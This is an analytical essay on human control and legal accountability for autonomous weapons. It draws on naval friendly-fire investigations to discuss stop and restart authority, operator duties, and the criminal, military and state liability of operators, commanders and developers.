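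The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation at length. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the crew on watch didn't know it was down. The ship's link to the network that shares aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The ship had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

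The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. When the identification system is broken, a friendly jet gives no friendly reply, just like an enemy missile. A crew that knows about the fault can discount the missing reply, but this crew had no reason to.

*Gettysburg* was responsible for the carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to air defence. The captain told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

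U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting if necessary, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

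A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

An order after five minutes was too late to protect either jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. An order in the first few seconds might have prevented the second launch. To prevent the first, somebody would have had to question the identification before the captain fired, or make sure beforehand that everyone on watch knew the equipment was faulty.

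The investigators held the captain responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had poor awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

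The Navy removed the captain from his post in January 2025. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against everyone involved in operating the ship's systems, but it censored the details, so outsiders can't tell how it treated the people who failed to speak up. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

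### Who may stop an attack, and who may restart it

Both captains clearly had the authority to fire, but nobody else managed to interrupt them. One remedy is to let anyone on the team stop an attack but only the commander restart it. American soldiers already work this way on firing ranges, where anyone who sees something dangerous calls a cease-fire and the person running the range decides when to resume.

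The main argument for the rule is that a mistaken stop usually does much less harm than a wrong strike. Suppose that in 1,000 dives, 20 are wrong and nobody in the present team would stop them. One more person with the right to stop dives catches 10 of those and wrongly stops 2% of the other 980, or about 20. The change is worthwhile if preventing one wrong strike matters more than avoiding two delays, as it plainly does for munitions that can circle for two hours.

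The same figures have very different implications on a ship with a missile seconds away, because wrongly stopping a shot could kill the whole crew. The right to stop a shot should apply earlier in that case. Anyone could challenge an identification, or take a track out of automatic engagement, until the object came within a set distance. After that, the captain would decide alone.

Giving everyone the right to call a stop may also mean that nobody uses it. People across *Gettysburg*'s group had the information, and each could easily have assumed that someone better placed would speak up. Making each person responsible for acting on one fact helps. The drone's crew member must call a stop if a vehicle comes too close, and the electronic-warfare team must call one if it detects a decoy.

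An enemy might also imitate a call to stop. The crew can demand proof of identity from an outside caller, but a pilot under fire may not have time to give it. A sensible compromise is to pause for 60 seconds after any plausible call while somebody checks it. If false calls continued, the commander could require authentication for the rest of the mission, though this might delay the response to a genuine call.

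Restarting an attack needs more authority than stopping it because a stop usually means that somebody doubts a fact on which the attack depends. The commander knows the target's military value and can reconsider the whole plan. Reserving the decision for the commander also prevents one operator from repeatedly restarting an attack that another keeps stopping.

The drawback is that the commander may be busy, far away or too committed to finishing the mission. The table requires the commander to consult whoever called the stop. The commander should also state what has changed since the stop, even if it is only that a second source has contradicted the person who called it. If the commander can't do so, the munitions should stay paused.

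Some pauses don't need the commander's attention. The monitoring plan lets the attack resume once visibility rises above four kilometres, so the commander has already made that decision and an operator can carry it out. This should apply only to conditions that can be checked by measurement. If someone paused the attack because a truck "looked wrong", the commander should decide whether to resume, since a weather report can't resolve that concern.

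An order to resume has to specify the mode. In the second fatal Patriot accident of 2003, headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready while the battery was still set to fire automatically. For the eight munitions, the commander should say which ones may resume and whether they need approval to dive, and the operator should read back the settings the munitions report.

### What commanders owe operators

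Operators can use their authority well only if they know what the mission is for. Australian doctrine describes a commander's intent as a concise statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). For the munitions, it might read: "Silence the radars before the air raid at noon. Prefer missing a radar to striking near civilians. After noon, nothing here is worth attacking." An operator who has read this knows without asking that a radar found at 12.10 can be left alone.

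Commanders must also give operators a workable number of systems. By the earlier calculation, eight munitions need three operators, so if only one is available, the commander should launch fewer. An operator who becomes overloaded during the mission must be able to hand some munitions back, and if nobody else can take them, they should pause. Otherwise the operator remains formally responsible for dives that nobody is watching.

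Crews need to practise as a team, because individual qualifications don't show how well they work together. A strike-group official complained to the *Gettysburg* investigators that joint training had lasted only two days, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. *Vincennes* had left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. Fogarty still judged the crew adequately trained, except for the air-defence coordinator, who held the post where a double check was needed.

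Finally, operators need to know the machine's limits, including any new faults. The crew of *Gettysburg* could have treated a missing friendly reply with suspicion if somebody had told them about the faults in the identification system. Every operator should get a list of current faults at the start of each watch, with an explanation of how each one affects the picture on the screen. For example, "Camera 4 can't show people in shadow" is much more useful than "Camera 4 degraded".

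A commander may hesitate to list every weakness in the system, because operators could lose confidence in it or use the list as an excuse. But the list is meant to lower their confidence somewhat. An earlier study found that West Point cadets followed an aid less readily when they knew its testing was incomplete.

### What teammates owe

Teammates have to report information that contradicts the plan, even when they aren't sure it matters. An analyst who finds a newer picture of a site should report it before working out what it means. The report should give the source and time of the observation so the operator can judge it quickly.

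A challenge should state the fact, the danger and the action wanted, as in "Coach behind the truck. It's inside the blast. Abort four." The officer on the *Vincennes* said the aircraft might be an airliner but didn't ask anyone to do anything, so Rogers could acknowledge the warning without acting on it. "Possible airliner, check its altitude" would have been harder to acknowledge with a raised hand, because somebody would have had to read out the altitude.

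If the person with authority doesn't respond, the teammate should repeat the challenge once and then use the right to stop. Junior people find this difficult, especially when a senior officer seems certain. Commanders can make it easier by rehearsing it and by thanking people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary. People who get into trouble for a needless stop will probably keep quiet the next time.

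Anyone in the chain must also refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality is obvious to an ordinary person in that position. An order to attack radar crews who are visibly surrendering would qualify. Most doubtful cases are less clear. An operator who thinks the expected harm near a radar may be excessive should pause the munition and ask the commander, who may know something about the radar's value that changes the judgement.

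A soldier who refuses to fire a rifle prevents that shot, but an autonomous munition that attacks unless someone stops it will continue even if its operator refuses to take part and walks away. The operator has to refuse by aborting the attack, which is another reason why nobody should be able to take away an operator's power to abort during a mission. The law may also hold some people liable for failing to act.

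### Handovers

During a shift change, exactly one operator must be responsible for each munition at all times. Responsibility passes only after the outgoing operator names the munition and the incoming operator repeats its number and says "I have it". The handover briefing should cover the limits in force, current faults, paused munitions and the reason for each pause, and any unresolved challenges. It should also distinguish what someone observed from what the software inferred.

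A new commander needs a similar briefing, because the previous commander approved the attack based on their own judgement about civilian harm. The new commander should read that judgement and either say aloud that they accept it or pause the munitions. Otherwise, an attack could continue with nobody on duty who has weighed the risk.

Authority can also change hands during a fight. *Vincennes* received an order to take tactical control of *Sides* about three minutes before it fired. Fogarty concluded that the captain felt a greater duty to defend other ships because they were under his control. Such an order may be necessary, but it adds to the workload of someone about to make an irreversible decision, so a higher headquarters should delay it if it can.

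### Allies

Coalition partners may have different rules about what they can attack and how much supervision they require. In NATO operations, governments often keep a "red card", which lets a national representative withhold that country's forces from a particular strike but doesn't usually let the representative stop a strike by another country.

For a weapon that several allies operate together, the simplest arrangement is to apply the strictest limits of any country whose people are in the chain of command. Any ally could stop an attack, but restarting it would require the consent of both the commander and the country that stopped it. This gives each ally a good deal of power to obstruct, so a force that needs to move fast may prefer to keep each weapon under one nation's control from launch to impact.

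Allies need a shared way to stop a weapon even when one nation keeps control of it. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Allied aircraft need a common word for "cease fire" and a radio channel that reaches the person who can stop the weapon. Exercises should test that channel with the language differences and incompatible radios that crews will face. The *Gettysburg* case shows that a cease-fire call can fail even within one navy.

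### Crewed aircraft with autonomous companions

Several air forces are developing autonomous aircraft to fly beside crewed fighters. The fighter pilot may then be an operator supervising these aircraft, a teammate to other pilots, and a target at the same time. The pilot may have the best view of the fight but very little attention to spare.

The crew of the first F/A-18 that *Gettysburg* attacked watched a missile turn towards them. They had time to ask each other whether they were seeing the same thing and whether to eject. If they had been supervising two armed autonomous aircraft, nobody would have been watching those aircraft.

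The formation therefore needs a named successor, perhaps another pilot or a controller in a radar aircraft. When the pilot has to manoeuvre to survive, the autonomous aircraft should stop attacking until the successor says aloud that they have taken control. A silent transfer would be risky because the successor might also be evading a missile.

Holding fire at that moment could also leave the pilot without protection. Before take-off, the commander could allow an exception for shooting down missiles aimed at the formation, with tight limits on what counts as a missile. Attacks on other aircraft or on the ground would still need a person free to supervise them.

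### The operator in direct control

The table gives some powers to operators and others to commanders or the whole team. The division depends partly on which model of human control a force adopts. In the most familiar model, an operator watches the weapon and its target, decides, and can intervene until the last few seconds. This allows the operator to notice the coach, which no planner could have foreseen, and leaves little doubt about who made the final decision.

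But the final decision is only as good as the information behind it. Rogers turned the firing key himself, so in a narrow sense he had complete control, but the aircraft he believed he was shooting at didn't exist. Direct control also breaks down when there are too many weapons, when the link fails, or when events move faster than a person can think. It suits a small number of fairly slow weapons with a reliable link and an independent view of the target.

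### Control distributed across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate about human control pays too little attention to how armed forces make decisions. In NATO's targeting process, people exercise some control at every stage. Staff turn the commander's objectives into targets, check them, match weapons to them and obtain the commander's decision. Crews then plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the results.

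A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on a planned target may never see what it hits. If we ask only whether the pilot had meaningful control, we overlook most of the people who controlled the strike. Treating control as distributed among them also helps us notice errors that an operator can't correct, such as the outdated record of the school at Minab.

Minab also shows the weakness of this model, which spreads responsibility across reviewers. If each reviewer assumes that an earlier stage has verified the site, nobody may check the one fact that matters. A force can reduce this risk by making one named person at each stage answer for one stated fact, and by letting later stages send a target back. Distributed control works best for fixed targets that staff have time to study. It helps little when a coach arrives after launch, unless someone in the chain is still watching.

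### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues think "control" is the wrong word for increasingly autonomous machines, because it implies the machines can do little by themselves and people will manage every move. They prefer "meaningful human command". In the Australian doctrine they cite, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and their work is to make decisions and lead. Control is the narrower authority to direct part of what others do.

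They build on mission command, a tradition that goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's official philosophy. A leader sets the aim, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Applied to machines, this approach would let a commander give a swarm an objective and firm limits without approving each movement.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) had earlier proposed setting those limits through an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, a document in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Responsible people would deliberate carefully and authorise a machine's future actions before an operation puts them under pressure. The directive is meant for situations where many machines act in parallel, or where a machine acts too fast for people to follow or so rarely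 that nobody can stay attentive.

She proposes changing the speed at which people experience the decisions. Simulators would slow down fast systems so that people could work through each choice, and speed up slow ones so that weeks of patrol became a series of events. People would watch swarms run many times under different risks and be shown the results. They would also need long experience of the system in trials and exercises before signing anything.

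For the eight munitions, the simulator could stretch a 20-second dive into ten minutes, so that the commander could look at the coach, the radar and the town and decide, for each moment of the dive, what a munition should do if the link failed. It could also compress two hours of circling into a few minutes to show how often vehicles and radars came close together. The directive would record the resulting rules, the reasons for them and the conditions under which they expired.

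This is much better than telling an operator to supervise something too fast to follow. It suits a ship's last line of defence, where a person can think about the shot only in advance. It also suits uncrewed vessels that patrol for weeks and can alert a person when something unusual happens. Devitt describes an Australian surveillance boat, the Bluebottle, that sails itself and switches to remote control when it has to avoid a collision.

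The medical comparison is imperfect because a commander's directive puts other people at risk, while patients write directives about their own bodies. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that even in medicine, written directives often fail because people can't predict what they will want in circumstances they have never faced. They thought patients would usually do better to appoint someone to decide for them. The military equivalent is an operator who knows the commander's intent and can stop the attack when the directive doesn't fit the circumstances.

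Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand why they were given a task. A lieutenant who learns that the air raid has been cancelled can see that the radars no longer matter, but a munition will keep searching for them unless someone tells it to stop or its instructions cover the cancellation. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they ask whether machines can meet each principle of mission command and answer "Yes and No" for several of the principles.

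Devitt's chapter offers a method for writing directives but leaves their legal and ethical limits to be decided for each weapon. A poor directive could therefore do little more than authorize a launch. A reviewer could test a directive by giving it to an officer who didn't help write it, along with 20 situations from the simulator. If the officer couldn't say what the munitions should do in most of them, or gave answers the commander would reject, the directive wouldn't be ready.

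The unit near the town could put its existing rule for lost links into a directive. While the link works, the operators should keep the power to abort any attack, even one the directive allows.

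## Who is legally answerable: operator, teammate, commander and state

Anyone with the power to stop an attack may have to answer for not using it. The legal consequences depend more on what each person knew than on how many people died, so the same strike could lead to a life sentence, a reprimand or no punishment. SIPRI (2022) observes that the policy debate on autonomous weapons has paid little attention to how to hold people responsible in practice.

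Suppose munition four dives at a radar truck with a coach stopped behind it, and the explosion kills 30 of the coach's 40 passengers. Assume that this loss was clearly excessive for one radar, and that the two states at war have both joined Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The outcome could be quite different otherwise. The statute's crime of launching a disproportionate attack covers only international armed conflicts. The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye don't belong to the court, although it can still try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory.

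### The operator who saw the coach

Suppose the operator sees the coach as the weapon begins its dive and knows the coach will be within the blast radius. The abort button works, but the operator doesn't press it.

The Rome Statute punishes *launching* a disproportionate attack, but the operator launched this munition lawfully, more than an hour before the coach arrived, so the crime would have to be the failure to abort. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that most national criminal laws let a person commit a crime by omission if the person had a duty to act. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I also obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no such rule. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars still disagree about what the deletion implies.

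Bo thinks the duty to suspend an attack binds the people who carry it out, though a defence lawyer could argue that monitoring an attack isn't the same as carrying it out. To be criminally liable, the operator must also have been able to stop the attack, and this operator had just enough time. If orders had required the commander's consent first, the operator could not have stopped the attack in time and would have committed no crime.

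Liability for omission also seems limited to crimes that require a particular result. The protocol's version of the crime requires death or serious injury, but the statute's version doesn't. A national court applying the protocol could therefore convict this operator more easily than the ICC could.

For the mental element of a crime, Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) reports that ICC appeal judges have read this phrase as requiring virtual certainty. An operator who watches the coach sit inside the blast area until the last few seconds meets that standard, but one who thinks it will probably drive on is only taking a risk.

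Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, and Bo reports that the statute excludes it as a basis for liability. The protocol requires a "wilful" act, which the ICRC interprets in its commentary as including recklessness. For disproportionate attacks, however, the protocol also requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive, so a reckless operator may escape liability for such an attack under both treaties.

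Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. An operator who sincerely took the coach for an army bus has a defence, and so does one who accepted the seeker's label without looking properly. Automation bias therefore makes a supervisor less effective and harder to convict, although judges can disbelieve the supervisor's account.

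An order to let the dive continue would be a weaker defence. It would excuse the operator only if he or she was legally obliged to obey it and didn't know it was unlawful, and if the order wasn't manifestly unlawful.

Someone who approves a target proposed by software has performed an act, so the difficulty about omissions doesn't arise. Prosecutors must still prove the mental element, and an officer who approves a strike on a school because every record classifies it as a barracks doesn't know that it is a school. The UN mission was addressing this point when it said that the failure at Minab "went beyond negligence", because negligence alone isn't enough to convict someone of directing or launching an unlawful attack.

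### The teammate who kept quiet

Now suppose glare fills the operator's picture. The crew member flying the observation drone sees the coach clearly and doesn't mention it. The operator doesn't know the coach is there and commits no crime.

Article 25 covers people who assist a crime, but only if someone commits or attempts the crime and the helper acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Here the operator committed no crime for the teammate to assist, and a teammate who was merely tired or indifferent had no such purpose. If the teammate wanted the passengers dead and knew the operator couldn't see them, a prosecutor could argue that the teammate committed the crime through the operator. Article 25 allows this even when the other person is innocent.

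The teammate's liability depends heavily on their equipment. Under the allocation in the previous section, the drone's crew member has a separate abort button and must stop a dive if a vehicle comes too close. A crew member who knowingly fails to press it is in the same legal position as the operator who saw the coach. Without the button, the crew member could only have passed on a warning, and the operator's abort command would have arrived too late, so a prosecutor could hardly claim that the crew member's silence caused the deaths. The button protects civilians but exposes one more person to prosecution, which commanders should explain when they assign the job.

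If the operator had known about the coach too, there would be a crime to assist. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that people can assist a crime by doing nothing. In 2009 its appeal judges upheld the conviction of Veselin Šljivančanin, a Yugoslav army officer, for aiding torture by failing to protect prisoners he had a duty to protect. The tribunal required only that the accused know he was assisting a crime, which is a less strict test than the Rome Statute's requirement of purpose.

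### The commander who gave one operator eight munitions

Suppose instead that the staff ask for three operators but the commander assigns one. Two munitions dive six seconds apart. The operator aborts the first, but the second hits the coach before the operator can abort it.

The operator did everything possible and isn't guilty of anything. The commander's decision left the coach unprotected, but to convict the commander of launching a disproportionate attack, a prosecutor would have to prove the commander knew that this attack would cause excessive harm. By the earlier calculation, there was about a 7.5% chance that two of the eight dives would start less than ten seconds apart. Civilians would also have to be near the target of the second dive, so excessive harm was far from virtually certain.

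The commander probably also breached the duty to take precautions. But as Bo points out, neither the protocol nor the statute makes such a breach a crime in itself.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case if the commander had known that the seeker often mistook lorries and coaches for radar trucks. Launching the weapon near busy roads could then be an indiscriminate attack, which strikes military objects and civilians without distinction. Neither treaty defines a separate crime for every attack of this kind, so the Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC have treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo thinks this fits awkwardly, because that crime suggests an intention to target civilians, while the typical indiscriminate attacker doesn't care enough who gets hit.

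### An error nobody could foresee

In the last case there is no radar truck. A new tracking unit on the coach develops a fault and gives off a signal that happens to match an entry in the seeker's library. At the same moment, a defect that thorough testing had never revealed makes the operator's screen show an empty road. Nobody knew, or could reasonably have known, about either fault.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, calls this kind of situation the "hard case" in *War Torts*, a 2016 article on autonomous weapons. No individual acts intentionally or recklessly, but the weapon does something that would be a serious violation of IHL. Since a war crime requires a wilful act, she concludes that an autonomous weapon can't at present commit one. Everyone in the unit could also rely on mistake of fact.

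This defence gets weaker after the first accident. Spadaro argues that a first malfunction puts the operator and the commander on notice, and that the commander may have to take the system out of service until it is fixed. The argument is strong when the fault is bound to recur. But if the munition misreads one coach in 1,000, someone who launches it again is still aware of only a small risk, and Article 30 requires more. Notice would count for much more before a court-martial.

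### Why command responsibility fits badly

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems like the natural way to hold a careless commander responsible. It makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they failed to control the forces properly, knew or should have known about the crimes, and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. "Should have known" is close to negligence, which is much easier to prove than virtual certainty. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

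Additional Protocol I contains an older version of command responsibility. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches. Article 86 holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have enabled them to recognise it and didn't take all feasible measures. International Criminal Court records note that the protocol's negotiators deliberately dropped the phrase "should have known". But the protocol refers to "penal or disciplinary responsibility" and to breaches, which include failures less serious than war crimes. Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* likewise says that a commander can violate international humanitarian law through conduct that isn't an ICC crime.

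Both versions require a subordinate to have done something wrong. The operator who watched the coach and did nothing meets that requirement, so a commander who knew that operators regularly let dives continue with civilians in view, and took no action, could share the guilt. The overloaded operator doesn't meet it, having committed neither a crime nor a breach. Of the people in these four cases, the commander who ignored the staff's advice probably made the worst decision that didn't involve malice or knowing indifference, and is also beyond the ICC's reach.

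Spadaro gives several reasons why a prosecutor can't treat the munition as the commander's subordinate. ICC trial judges listed signs of effective control in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose conviction the appeal judges later overturned. They include the power to promote, remove and discipline people, which makes no sense for a munition. Defenders of the idea reply that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict it to an area, but this is true of every weapon. A munition also has no intent, so it can't commit the underlying crime. The commander can't punish it or refer it to a prosecutor either, which Article 28 requires commanders to do when a crime has occurred.

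Command responsibility still applies between the people who use these weapons, so Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) goes too far in concluding that it "would never be available" for them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a further difficulty, which is that the delay between authorising an attack and carrying it out lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. The delay is up to two hours for the eight munitions and could be weeks for a vessel on patrol.

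### Proposed repairs

The most ambitious recent proposal, Scharf and Bazzy's *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026), would have judges treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to have the system properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would require live monitoring and a means of override. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system. Developers and procurement officers could also count as commanders, because they shape which targets the software selects. People who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely would be liable as accessories.

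Treating software as a subordinate has the advantage that a careless commander would face the "should have known" standard. But under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and calling software a subordinate is an analogy. Spadaro objects that this kind of change would make anybody in supposed control liable for negligence, although criminal law normally punishes people only for their own fault. It is also hard to see how a procurement officer who may have bought the system three years earlier could have stopped a particular strike.

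One of Scharf and Bazzy's examples suggests that existing law can sometimes do more than they acknowledge. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. A person, not the software, decided how many deaths to accept. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, people in the military had warned that the strike would destroy several apartment buildings. If those warnings reached whoever approved it, a prosecutor could try to prove under existing law that the attack was knowingly disproportionate.

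Other writers would leave Article 28 as it is. Bo wants a treaty that gives individual operators duties to act and guarantees that they can, according to the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*. She has examined the underlying law in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). Such a treaty would settle the case of the operator who saw the coach, and it is fair, because nobody would be punished for an attack they couldn't stop. It wouldn't cover the commander who assigned too many munitions.

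*Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) proposes a new offence of negligently deploying an autonomous weapon. A commander could then be charged directly, without anyone having to imagine a subordinate who committed the crime. Many lawyers are reluctant to treat carelessness like deliberate killing, and an international offence of negligence could weaken the stigma of a war crime, so national law is a better place for it. Germany already punishes commanders for negligent supervision as a separate, lesser offence, with up to three years in prison, though that offence still requires a crime by a subordinate.

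Strict liability, which requires no fault, also has some support. Scharf and Bazzy reject it, and Crootof, whom Spadaro quotes, considers it unjust to punish commanders for actions they can neither predict nor punish. Spadaro would rather ensure that some person has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible. That seems right, but it doesn't help when a force has failed to ensure such control and the attack has already happened.

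### Military offences

Courts-martial can already punish carelessness. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit dereliction of duty if they neglect a duty they knew of or reasonably should have known of. The 2019 edition of the American court-martial manual sets a maximum of three months' confinement for neglect, or 18 months if the neglect leads to death. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, punishable by up to two years in prison.

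These offences fit the commander with one operator for eight munitions much better than any war crime does. A prosecutor must show that the commander had a duty to provide enough operators and neglected it, but need not prove what the commander knew about the coach. The staff's written request for three operators would be strong evidence.

A duty has to exist before anyone can neglect it, so the wording of orders matters. "Anyone may pause" gives the drone's crew member a power, and a court could find it hard to decide whether failing to use it was an offence. "The drone crew member must stop any dive if a vehicle comes within 600 metres" states a duty, which leaves much less room for dispute. Clear wording also helps the overloaded operator. If orders require an operator with too many munitions to hand some back, and this operator tried to, there was no neglect.

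An eighteen-month sentence for the deaths of 30 people matches the officer's fault more closely than the harm. An officer who miscalculated a workload has done something very different from one who wanted the passengers dead, even if the result is the same. Many relatives will still see the sentence as an insult. Armed forces also try their own members, and they may find it easier to charge an operator than to question a commander's plan.

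### What the state owes

The state is answerable in more cases than any individual. Under Article 4 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, drafted by a UN commission of lawyers, whatever a state organ does counts as an act of the state, and an army is a state organ. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that Article 4 therefore attributes the use of an autonomous system by a state's own forces to the state, whether a person or a machine carried out the particular action. If an armed group or a company operates the weapon, Article 8 may apply instead, but only if the state directed or controlled the operation. International judges have held that financing, equipping and helping to plan it aren't enough.

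Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that the UN's work on autonomous weapons clearly reaffirms the state's responsibility. But to show that a state broke the law when civilians died, somebody still has to identify a rule that its forces breached.

| What happened | War crime | Military offence | Breach of IHL by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator saw the coach and did nothing | Operator, if the court accepts omissions | Operator | Yes, failure to suspend the attack |
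| The teammate kept quiet | Teammate, given intent, or knowledge and an abort button | Teammate, if orders required a warning | Probably, since the force had the information |
| The commander assigned too many munitions | Probably nobody | Commander | Probably, failure to take feasible precautions |
| Nobody could have foreseen the error | Nobody | Nobody | Probably none |

Victims may receive no money even after a clear breach. Additional Protocol I makes a state liable to pay compensation "if the case demands", but the state owes this to another state, and relatives usually have no international court where they can claim it. They mostly cannot claim in national courts either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ruled that Italy had wrongly allowed its courts to hear claims against Germany over Second World War crimes.

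A government can take up its citizens' case, as Iran did over Flight 655. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in 1989, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The settlement came almost eight years after the shootdown, and the families got the money because their government was willing to sue.

### War torts

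A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof's 2016 article proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious violations of IHL by its autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. She compared this with the growth of accident law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to hurt. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) also distinguishes civil liability, which usually leads to compensation, from criminal liability, which can lead to prison.

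In *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, Crootof (2022) goes further. She points out that nobody has to pay for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians die, and she proposes to change this for weapons in general. This matters when nobody could have foreseen the error, because a state can argue that an honest and reasonable mistake broke no rule. A scheme limited to violations would then leave those passengers' families with nothing.

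Liability could also change what armed forces buy. Suppose each mission carries a 1% risk of a strike that kills 30 civilians, and the state must pay $200,000 for each death. The expected cost per mission is

0.01 × 30 × $200,000 = $60,000

If a second operator would halve the risk, employing one saves $30,000 a mission in expected compensation. A finance ministry might approve the post for that saving alone, without considering the intervention window.

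Compensation alone may not deter a rich state, which could treat $60,000 as a minor addition to the cost of eight munitions and carry on. The families also wouldn't learn from the payment who made the decision. War torts are therefore much better as an addition to prosecution than as a substitute for it. Governments that resist binding rules in Geneva are also unlikely to accept war torts voluntarily.

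Nayak and colleagues suggest a narrower rule for autonomous cyber weapons. The state would be responsible for whatever the system did within its authorisation, unless the state proved both that the system met a threshold of human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. For munitions, this exception would lead to disputes over whether misreading a coach's signal is "outside" the parameters, and the families would have to wait for the answer.

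### Developers and suppliers

Engineers could be criminally liable if they built a weapon to kill civilians, but a conviction for ordinary defects is improbable. Spadaro notes that a prosecutor would have to show that the law of war already applied when the engineers did their work, and that the work was connected to the conflict and caused the crime. Article 25's rule on assistance applies to software suppliers only if they also share the purpose of facilitating a crime. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) raises the concern that humans remain formally responsible while privately designed systems increasingly shape the decision beforehand.

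Civil claims are easier in principle because, as Rethinking SLIC observes, negligence doesn't require the mental element of a crime. In practice, they face other barriers. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build the Aegis system, and in 1992 an American appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. The buyer can partly address this through a contract that requires the supplier to disclose known faults and to pay if it hides them.

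### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think the trouble goes deeper than the law. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people can't be responsible for the behaviour of learning machines that they can neither control nor predict. Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to weapons in 2007. Their arguments fit together roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
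2. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person could control and foresee it.
3. Some autonomous weapons will kill in ways that no designer, commander or operator could control or foresee.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those deaths as the designer, commander or operator.
5. The machine can't be responsible, because it can't suffer punishment.
6. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those deaths, and using such weapons is wrong.

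If Sparrow is right, better laws won't help, because punishing the commander would mean punishing someone who isn't to blame.

### Commanders who accept a known risk

The most direct reply is to challenge premise 2. A commander who knows that a munition sometimes hits the wrong vehicle doesn't have to foresee which vehicle it will be. Suppose each mission carries a 1% risk of killing civilians in a way that nobody can stop. Over 300 missions, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A commander who orders all 300 can't plausibly claim to be surprised by the deaths. This commander will probably still escape criminal liability, because a prosecutor has to prove knowledge about one particular attack, but the moral responsibility is fairly clear.

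Sparrow argues that the more a machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. He compares such machines with child soldiers, who act for themselves but aren't fully responsible for what they do. But the comparison seems to support blaming the person who sent the machine, since most people readily blame the officer who gave the child a rifle.

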